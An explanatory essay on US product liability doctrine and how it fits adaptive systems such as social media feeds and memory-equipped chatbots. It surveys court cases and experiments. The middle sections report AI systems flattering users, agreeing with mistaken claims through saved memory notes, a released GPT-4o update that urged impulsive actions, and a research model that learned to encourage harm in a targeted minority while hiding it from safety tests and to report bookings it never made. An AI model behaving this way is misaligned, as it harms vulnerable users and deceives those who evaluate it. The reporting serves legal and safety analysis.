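# Product liability and systems that adapt to their users

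## How the law decides that a product is defective

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. In the United States it is mostly state law. Judges developed it during the twentieth century through cases about goods that were finished when they left the factory, such as cars, power tools, soda bottles and ladders.

Plaintiffs now rely on the same law against software that is never finished in that sense. A recommender system, the software behind a social media feed, ranks content for each user by predicting how that user will respond. A chatbot with memory adapts its replies to what the user has told it before. Both are adaptive systems, meaning products whose behavior toward a user changes in response to that user's data or conduct, though the companies often dispute that these systems are products. Plaintiffs have sued social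 media companies over harm to adolescents in federal court in Oakland and state court in Los Angeles, and they have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in state court in San Francisco. Many of the disputes in those suits concern what judges meant by "defect" when they were considering products such as ladders and saws.

### From the careless maker to the defective product

Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, traces the law back to an English decision of 1842, *Winterbottom v. Wright*. Under it, an injured person could sue a manufacturer for negligence only if the two had a contract. That rule suited face-to-face trade, but it left a shop's customer with no claim against the factory. New York's highest court abandoned the rule in 1916, in a suit against the carmaker Buick. Buyers could then sue, but they still had to prove negligence, meaning that the maker had failed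 to take reasonable care, and the evidence was usually in the maker's own files.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injury it causes even if nobody proves that the maker was careless. Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California argued for this rule in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He reasoned that responsibility should fall wherever it would most reduce the danger, and that manufacturers can foresee and prevent hazards that their customers cannot. The whole court adopted the rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), in which a home power tool had thrown a piece of wood at its user.

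The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took up the rule in 1965 in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. A Restatement summarizes case law and binds nobody until a court adopts it, but almost every state adopted this section within a few years. Under section 402A, anyone in the business of selling a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for the physical harm that results, even if the seller took every possible care. The rule applies only if the product reaches the user without substantial change in the condition in which the seller sold it, which matters a good deal for software.

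### Three kinds of defect

Liability under section 402A depended on the meaning of "defect", which its drafters explained mainly through a comment about what an ordinary consumer would contemplate. That explanation was enough for an exploding bottle, but it was less help when a machine worked exactly as its engineers had planned and still hurt someone. The ALI's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, sorts defects into three kinds. Courts have widely adopted this division, according to the casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, published by CALI.

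A unit has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit made to that design shares it. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks, which is called failure to warn. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California gave an example of each: the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes, an earthmover built without rear-view mirrors, and a telescope with poor instructions for attaching its sun filter.

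One accident can lead to more than one kind of claim. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1994, a wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro broke loose in a collision and, she said, drove the floor of the car up into her feet. She blamed a porous weld on her own car, which would be a manufacturing defect. She also blamed the shape of the frame and the placement of the bracket on all such Camaros, which would be a design defect.

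A manufacturing defect is the easiest kind to judge, because a jury can compare the defective unit with the maker's plans or with properly made units from the same production line. Neither comparison reveals a design defect, because the plans and the other units share the flaw. Courts therefore developed two other tests for these.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. William Caserta bought a ladder in late 1991 and used it for normal household work. The following April, he set it on firm ground and climbed up to repair the boards along his roof, and the ladder popped, twisted and collapsed under him. The trial judge stopped the case, reasoning that jurors could only guess whether the ladder had a defect. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed in *Caserta v. Holland Ladder Manufacturing*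 (2000), with one judge dissenting. Caserta did not have to name the flaw or suggest a better ladder, because a collapse in ordinary use was enough to let a jury decide whether the ladder was defective.

The ordinary consumer's expectations do little to help someone injured by a power saw, because everyone expects the blade to cut. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its avoidable risks outweigh the burden of avoiding them. Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting a board on a Ryobi table saw that his employer had bought for $179 when his left hand slipped into the blade. His chief witness, Stephen Gass, had invented SawStop, a mechanism that detects contact with flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the body of the saw. Gass put the added cost at less than $150. Ryobi's lawyers replied that the mechanism would make the saw heavier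 and more expensive, and Gass conceded on cross-examination that wet wood could set it off. The jury awarded $1.5 million, and the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011).

Ryobi had also argued that Osorio was really attacking cheap portable saws as a class. American courts have generally refused to condemn a whole category of product, such as cigarettes, when nobody can point to a safer version. The First Circuit accepted that limit but found that Osorio's claim did not exceed it, since the jurors had heard hours of testimony about a specific alternative. Courts must still judge how far a redesign can go before it becomes a different product. An earlier federal court had refused to hold a Volkswagen microbus to the crash standards of an ordinary car, because buyers chose the microbus for the features that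 made it less protective.

California uses both tests, a rule that comes from *Barker*. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine like a large forklift, on sloping ground at a building site. He was filling in for the regular operator, who later testified that he had called in sick because he was afraid of the lifts scheduled for that day. The load began to tip, and falling lumber struck Barker as he scrambled clear. The judge told the jurors that a defective design was one "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the manufacturer by ten votes to two.

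The Supreme Court of California threw out the verdict and the instruction. It thought that section 402A had used consumer expectations to limit what makers owed, so that an obvious danger could never be a defect. The court made those expectations a minimum standard instead. A plaintiff in California can win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Failing that, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on makers because they have most of the facts about the feasibility and cost of alternatives.

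*Soule* established when a jury may use the first test. General Motors wanted the court to abolish it, arguing that it is impossible to define and that ordinary people know little about how safe a complex product can be. The Supreme Court of California kept the test but limited it to cases where the everyday experience of a product's users is enough to show that the design fell below minimum safety. A bus passenger thrown from a seat with no grab bar in reach had such a case, and she needed only photographs of the interior as evidence of the design. Soule did not, because drivers have no settled expectations about how a wheel bracket will behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed. In a case like hers, jurors must weigh the design's risks against its benefits, with the help of experts. The trial judge had wrongly offered the jury both tests, but the court found the error harmless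 and Soule kept her $1.65 million.

Other states use several different tests. In Clune's survey, only seven keep the classic consumer-expectations test, while sixteen jurisdictions use risk-utility and also make the plaintiff prove a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. Ohio is now among the sixteen, so a plaintiff with Caserta's ladder might have a harder time there today.

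### Why fault came back

The requirement of an alternative design comes from section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third). It brings design law close to the negligence standard that strict liability had replaced, as the section's drafters acknowledged. Twerski and Henderson (2009) write in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that the drafters of section 402A were thinking almost entirely of manufacturing defects. When many design cases began to reach juries in the 1970s, judges still spoke of strict liability but in practice asked whether the maker had chosen sensibly. Jurors can treat a ladder that collapses much like one that was badly made, because it failed to do its job. Osorio's saw did its job perfectly, so Osorio could complain only that someone should have designed it differently. It is hard to judge that design decision without asking what a reasonable person would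 have decided.

Twerski and Henderson say that they set out to capture Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence in plain words. In that formula a person is careless to skip a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the accident *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

In a design case, *B* is the extra cost of the alternative design, including any usefulness it takes away, and *P* × *L* is the expected harm it would prevent. For the saw, *B* is $150 and *L* is the jury's $1.5 million, so the brake is worth fitting if it would prevent one such injury for every 10,000 saws. Real cases rarely allow such an exact calculation, and the First Circuit refused to make Osorio prove one, leaving the jurors to balance cost, weight and danger themselves.

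Claims about warnings came to resemble negligence claims more directly, because saying that a maker failed to warn already implies that it should have done so. It is also hard to fault a seller for not warning of a danger that nobody could have known about, and most American courts hold sellers responsible only for dangers that were knowable at the time of sale.

Scholars disagree about how completely the law has returned to fault. Twerski and Henderson claim that in the overwhelming majority of states a design case reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. They were defending a rule they had written, and Clune, who counted the states' formal rules, found far less agreement. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Clune also reports that plaintiffs in the pure consumer-expectations states nearly always bring evidence of an alternative.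 Clune's stronger objection is that the cost of designing a better product before reaching a jury is much the same obstacle that strict liability was supposed to remove. In California, which remains the large exception, a maker that behaved reasonably throughout can still lose if jurors decide with hindsight that the design was unsafe.

### The user's conduct, the cause and the crowd of similar suits

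Misuse defeats a claim only when the maker had no reason to expect it. The maker should have designed for foreseeable misuse, such as putting an inexperienced worker like Barker on a loader.

Under comparative fault, jurors assign the injured person a share of the blame, and the court usually reduces the award to match. Osorio's jury found him 35 percent at fault, but he kept the full award because the jurors also found that Ryobi had breached an implied warranty, and the reduction did not apply to that claim.

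The plaintiff must show that the defect was a substantial factor in causing the injury. If the collision would have broken Soule's ankles even in a perfectly designed car, General Motors was not liable for the design.

When hundreds or thousands of people sue over the same product, US courts often send the cases to one judge, who handles shared evidence and early motions. Federal courts do this through multidistrict litigation (MDL), and California courts do it through a Judicial Council coordinated proceeding (JCCP). A few cases, called bellwethers, then go to trial first. Their verdicts ordinarily bind only the parties to those cases, but they help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

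### One design, identical units, one moment of sale

These rules are based on the idea that a product is one design, copied into identical units that each pass from maker to buyer on a particular day. An adaptive system does not fit this idea because its behavior depends partly on its user and keeps changing after release.

The test for a manufacturing defect relies most openly on comparison with identical units. Jurors compare the product with the maker's intended result or, in the words of the Supreme Court of California in *Barker*, with "other ostensibly identical units of the same product line". Proof of causation often relies on such comparisons too. Soule's experts pointed to another Camaro, in another real collision, to show what such a crash normally does to the car and its driver.

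The consumer-expectations test depends on what an ordinary user would expect of the product. Jurors can judge this for a ladder because they have all climbed similar ladders, and *Soule* allows the test only where such shared experience exists.

The risk-utility test depends on a single design whose risks and benefits jurors can add up across everyone who uses it. *Barker* gives the example of a car's fuel tank. Moving it might have spared one plaintiff but burned more people in more common kinds of crash. The alternative design that jurors compare with the original is also a single design. A warning is likewise a single text, which the maker writes for the whole public before knowing who will read it.

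All of them depend on the product's condition when it was sold. Caserta had to offer evidence that nobody had altered the ladder since it left the factory, and Soule's jury had to find that the defect was there when the car left General Motors' hands. *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997) describes the new Restatement's opening chapter, its centerpiece, as dealing with defects at the time of sale. In most design cases, the plaintiff's safer alternative must also have been available at that time. A separate chapter on liability that does not depend on a defect at the time of sale covers later duties to warn past buyers or recall what they bought.

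## How systems adapt to their users and what experiments show

A court determining an adaptive system's condition on a given day has to find out what had changed by then, for which users, and through which mechanism. Four mechanisms are easy to confuse. A feed sorts posts differently for each user. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. Many chatbots also save notes about a user and use them in later conversations. A company can also retrain its model on users' reactions, which changes the product for everyone. Each mechanism has its own adaptation rule, the part of the design that determines how the system's behavior changes with the user, as distinct from any single output.

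### Sorting a feed

A recommender system gives every post a score for each user and shows the highest scores first. X (2026) describes the steps in the notes to the published code of its "For You" feed. The software fetches the user's recent history of likes, replies and shares. It then gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A neural network estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking the post, sharing it, pausing over it or muting its author. The estimates go into one sum:

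*Score* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*(*action*ᵢ)

Here *P* is the estimated probability of an action and *w* is the weight the company gives it. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

In an invented example, a like counts 1, a share counts 5 and a tap on "not interested" counts −10. Two users, Ana and Ben, might each see a video about extreme dieting or a football clip.

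| User | Post | P(like) | P(share) | P(not interested) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Diet video | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.14 |
| Ana | Football clip | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Ben | Diet video | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.43 |
| Ben | Football clip | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40 |

Ana gets the diet video first and Ben gets the football clip, although the weights and the network are the same for both. If Ana shares the video, the share is added to her history, and the network may then estimate a 0.10 chance that she shares the next diet video. That video would score 0.34, although the company had changed nothing. If the company instead cut the weight of a share from 5 to 1, Ana's diet video would fall to −0.10, below the football clip at 0.01.

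The company controls the weights and the network, and users control only their own conduct and a few buttons. An analysis of Twitter's 2023 formula from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University found that predicted negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. The analysis also described the formula's apparent omission of pausing as a good thing, because people pause over things they would never choose to share. However, X's 2026 list of predicted actions includes pausing.

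The software stores a user's history and the posts it has already served. Reconstructing an old ranking would also require the weights and the network from that day, and platforms change their weights often. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to republish X's code every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). But *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that the release omitted the training data and the final model. X has since added a miniature trained model that lets outsiders run the algorithm's steps but not recreate a real person's feed.

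A platform can switch off personal ranking by showing posts in chronological order. Researchers working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram and found no effect on political attitudes. Other researchers have kept the ranking but changed what it favors, using a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears on screen.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 American adults in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, for a week the extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds. On a 100-degree scale, feelings toward the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees among people who saw less of this content and cooled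 by 2.5 among those who saw more. When surveyed within the feed, people who saw less of it also rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad out of 100, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The 95 percent interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to nothing. Still, that group's posts were only reordered, so the order alone seems to have changed their feelings a little.

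*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X, run from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers assigned 9,386 adults to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which favored content such as constructive posts or credible news. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly. The alternatives had no effect on well-being.

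That last result would give a defendant only limited support. The experiment compared one ranked feed with another on desktop computers, and most of the changes concerned civic or political content. It did not test whether the normal feed harms people compared with no feed at all. Neither experiment included adolescents, whose injuries are the subject of the social media cases.

### Replying within one conversation

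A large language model, the software inside a chatbot, stays the same while someone talks to it, because training has already fixed its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Its input grows because the chatbot feeds it the earlier conversation again with each new message, and the model produces its reply from all of that text. By the two-hundredth message, the input is a text that no tester has seen.

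The user and the model write the conversation together, but the company chooses the model, adds hidden instructions and can intervene from outside. For example, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The transcript is a fairly complete record of what the user saw, and lawyers can use it as evidence, though it may not reveal the hidden instructions or which model replied. A user can end the adaptation by opening a new chat, unless the chatbot has a memory of the old one.

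In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens.

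Outside researchers have mostly measured sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. Their results suggest that the length of a conversation does not explain sycophancy well by itself. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports 80,433 trials on six models by Prasad (2026), in which a longer conversation reliably affected sycophancy only in models below roughly 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the earlier turns leaned toward agreement or correction mattered much more.

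In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) got a similar result with fourteen models. They wrote 3,298 test messages from fictional users, each with a claim they had already labeled as sound or unsound, so models were not penalized for agreeing with someone who was right. They put about 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of conversation before each message. Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points when the conversation was about mathematics, science and coding. It rose by 1.7 to 2.6 points when the conversation contained personal material, even if that material came from a different fictional user. Long chats about homework and long chats about one's marriage are therefore different conditions of use. None of this tests OpenAI's claim directly, since agreeing with a bad argument is a different failure from helping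 someone hurt themselves.

OpenAI has since consulted more than 170 mental health experts, and it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80 percent. In 2026 it tested short safety summaries that give the model context to recognize a danger that builds up gradually. With them, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. A plaintiff hurt by an earlier version will treat these figures as proof that a safer design was possible.

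### Saving notes for the next conversation

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into three steps. Software extracts short snippets from a conversation and stores them, retrieves the relevant ones when the user returns, and places them in front of the new question, where the model treats them as background.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, give an example of how adapting to a user can go wrong. A simulated user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent, a chatbot that can also carry out tasks, records this preference in its profile of the user. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method. In the guide, the agent tells the client to catalog every item under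 Sentimental Archiving.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real users. Thirty-eight students used a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask, about 90 queries each. The researchers condensed each student's history into a memory profile and asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Forum members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong in all ten, so a reply that did not even hint at fault counted as sycophantic. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30 percent of the time with no context, and a memory profile raised its rate by about 45 points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The raw conversations raised the same three models' rates by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-5.1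 did not change significantly.

Jain and colleagues suspect that a summary does more damage than the full conversation because of the instruction to personalize that accompanies a profile. Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which in their tests tended to keep the user's mistake and lose the assistant's correction. They generated conversations in which a user voiced a misconception, ran them through three commercial memory systems, and then put the relevant question to five models. They counted how often the answer switched from the right one to the user's wrong one. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6 percent of the time with the full chat and 40.2 percent of the time with notes from the memory system Mem0. The effect was far smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 percent of the time with the full chat and 2.6 to 3.7 percent of the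 time with notes, depending on the memory system.

Varying the conversations gave some support to the extraction theory. When the assistant had pushed back against the misconception, the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent on moral questions, so the correction had apparently not been saved in the notes. When the user had accepted the correction, the rate dropped to 6.9 percent. Memory also helped when the user had been right all along, correcting 72 to 87 percent of the models' wrong moral answers, and anyone arguing that memory is a defect would have to weigh that benefit.

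The placement of a user profile also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the matching fictional user directly before each test message, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across their fourteen models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

Some newer models do much better. Mao and colleagues tested sixteen models in two agent programs, with 1,600 tasks for each combination. In each task, a user made a claim in one chat, and a second chat could draw on the first only through saved notes. Answers in the second chat relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6 percent where it had not. The agents decided what to save, so some of that gap may come from claims they would have gone along with anyway. GPT-5.5 failed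 in 70.8 percent of runs in one program and 53.5 percent in the other, while its successor GPT-6-Sol failed in 15.2 and 12.7 percent. Even among newer models, the failure rate more than doubled when the agent had saved the claim. The program around the model could matter as much as the model. GLM-5.1, for example, failed in 69.6 percent of runs in one program and 20.7 percent in the other.

Personalization can make a model more or less willing to challenge its user, depending on the model's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models and found that personalization generally made them more emotionally validating. When they had personal information, models acting as advisers challenged the user's assumptions more, while models acting as social peers challenged them less. A plaintiff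 would therefore need to know which role the chatbot was playing.

Control over memory is split between the user, who supplies the material, and the company, whose software selects what to keep. Saved notes can be the clearest record left by any of the four mechanisms. In the agent programs that Mao and colleagues tested, the notes are files that a person can open and edit. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. Developers can also turn memory off without changing the model. When the researchers strongly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save notes, its failures fell to the level of runs with no saved note. Editing the notes helped less, cutting failures from 36.3 to 30.3 percent in one program.

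### Retraining on users' reactions

Retraining changes the parameters themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does it. Engineers take a base model and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then have it reply to many prompts, rate those replies with reward signals, and adjust the model to make the higher-rated replies more likely. The signals measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. As with the feed, someone has to decide how much each signal counts.

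On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

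OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. It explained that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. It also said that memory sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

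Data on how people choose between competing replies give only weak support to the idea that people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets of such choices. The chosen reply was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected reply was, but only by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right.

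Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how training can go badly wrong even if most people give sensible feedback. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to people who wanted to use drugs, steal or hurt someone. In another, it booked travel with a tool that failed. When all the simulated users rewarded the wrong thing, the model learned to encourage drug use and report bookings it had not made.

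The researchers then had only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, which is unsurprising because harming 2 users in 100 hardly changes an average over all 100. The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the total, improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using a second model to screen out harmful examples stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then tried to talk users out of the trip.

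No real people took part, and the model was small even for 2024. The researchers chose the 2 percent figure, so it is not an estimate of how many ChatGPT users are vulnerable. The experiment does show that retraining can produce a single model for everyone that still treats a few users very differently. Lawyers who ask only how the product behaved on average could miss the behavior that injured their client.

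Only the company controls retraining. Users can rate responses or write custom instructions, but they cannot keep the old model when the company replaces it. The company's saved versions are a record of what changed, and OpenAI still had the earlier GPT-4o to go back to. The public had a less complete record. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it admitted that it had not announced the April one in advance and that its release notes had included too little detail about the changes.

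### Effects on the people who use them

Most of these experiments measure what a system does, but a product liability plaintiff has to prove an injury. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of effects on users, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

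People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. The associations were also small, at 0.03 for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and 0.10 for dependence on a scale from 1 to 5. The random assignment to voice or text gives firmer evidence. At equal use, both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

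Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Jain and colleagues mention a man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and came to believe that he was a superhero. Nobody in the trial came close to that amount of use. Amount of use may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. Some users gained social confidence, while others risked further isolation.

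None of these studies shows that an adaptive system caused a psychiatric illness, a suicide attempt or a death. The trial used questionnaires to measure loneliness, socializing, dependence and problematic use, and the sycophancy experiments scored text. OpenAI has acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", which is evidence about the product's behavior but doesn't establish what happened to the users. Settling the question by experiment would require exposing vulnerable people to a system that researchers suspect of harming them. Williams and colleagues cited the cost and ethical problems of such a test among their reasons for using simulated users.

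## Deciding whether software is a product

Strict liability covers only products, so a company sued over a feed or a chatbot usually begins by denying that it made one. In California, the judge rather than the jury decides this, because it is a question of law, as Judge Carolyn Kuhl noted in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023). The issue tends to come up in the first motion, when the judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A plaintiff who loses the point can often still sue for negligence, but then has to prove that the company was careless. In California, the plaintiff also can no longer rely on *Barker*, which can require the maker to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks.

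### Charts, mushrooms and electricity

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as real property and electricity, count as products if they are distributed and used in a way sufficiently similar to tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when sold commercially. The rule itself does not mention software.

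Courts dealt with printed information before they dealt with software. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a Las Vegas landing chart that a crew had used before a fatal crash in 1964. The chart's numbers were correct, but its overhead and side views of the approach seemed to share a scale, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The court upheld the finding that the chart was defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court held Jeppesen liable for a chart that accurately showed a faulty landing procedure from the federal government, because the chart was Jeppesen's own product.

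A California appeals court took the same view that year in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.*, where the chart left out the highest land near the airport. The trial judge had kept strict liability from the jury because he thought it applied only to things that are dangerous in themselves, such as explosives. The appeals court disagreed, saying that few goods could be deadlier than a chart with that omission.

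In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit limited the reach of these cases, which might otherwise have made publishers strictly liable for any false statement in print. Two people had eaten wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, and worried that strict liability for ideas would deter authors from sharing them. It left the chart cases in place because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product.

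Lawyers have quoted that remark ever since, although the case did not involve software and the remark was not part of the holding. The comparison behind it is more useful. It distinguishes things people rely on to do a job from things they read for information, and people use chatbots in both ways. The Restatement (Third) also criticizes the chart cases and favors treating a false chart as a misrepresentation.

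Electricity is the other standard example of an intangible product. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co.* (1985), a surge of 7,000 volts entered a woman's home and shocked her. A California appeals court allowed her to claim that the electricity was defective, partly because the utility could spread the cost among its customers. The rule applies only after the current has passed the customer's meter, which is roughly the moment of sale.

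### Algorithms and apps

In the leading appellate decision on an algorithm, *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that a risk-scoring algorithm was not a product. New Jersey judges consulted the algorithm when deciding whom to release before trial. June Rodgers sued after a man released under that system was charged with murdering her son days later. The court reasoned that a foundation had developed the algorithm for courts and did not distribute it commercially, and that it supplied information and recommendations. The decision is non-precedential. Its first reason does not help a company that earns money from a feed, but the second could, since a feed is also a list of recommendations.

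In *Hardin v. PDX, Inc.* (2014), a California appeals court came close to deciding whether software is a product. A patient went blind after taking a drug whose most serious warning was missing from the leaflet her pharmacy gave her. PDX, which supplied the pharmacy's software, had modified it so that pharmacies could print a shortened leaflet. PDX argued that information is not a product. The patient replied that her claim was about the program, not the information, and the court let the claim proceed without deciding whether her theory was legally correct.

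That reply has since become the standard one. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product because the plaintiff blamed its design for distracting the driver who hit him. In 2024, a federal court in Florida also treated the dating app Grindr as a product, noting that the company had designed, marketed and profited from it. An earlier suit against Grindr had failed under Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of others' content. Also in 2024, the federal judge handling suits by passengers who accuse Uber drivers of assault allowed some product claims about the Uber app to proceed. The defects alleged in these three apps did not lie mainly in how the apps adapted to the people who were hurt.

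### A course of conduct

Adaptation was central to the California social media cases. The plaintiffs alleged that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted them as minors, and that the companies' algorithms timed rewards to keep each user on the app. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the platforms were not products.

Kuhl's first reason for not applying product liability was that a platform is intangible and does not resemble tangible goods in the ways that led courts to create the doctrine. The doctrine helped buyers who had no contract with the manufacturer and could not have anticipated a hidden flaw. Social media users deal directly with the company, and they were complaining about something the companies had allegedly done on purpose. Kuhl called the alleged defects "features" and not "bugs", so she saw no need for a doctrine that imposes liability without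 regard to moral responsibility.

Second, Kuhl thought that the tests for a design defect "proceed from the premise that a product is a static thing". Everyone knows what a lawn mower is for, but a grandmother may want a platform only for pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants it to find customers. Each user's experience also changes as the algorithm responds. She saw no single set of expectations or benefits that a jury could use to apply the tests.

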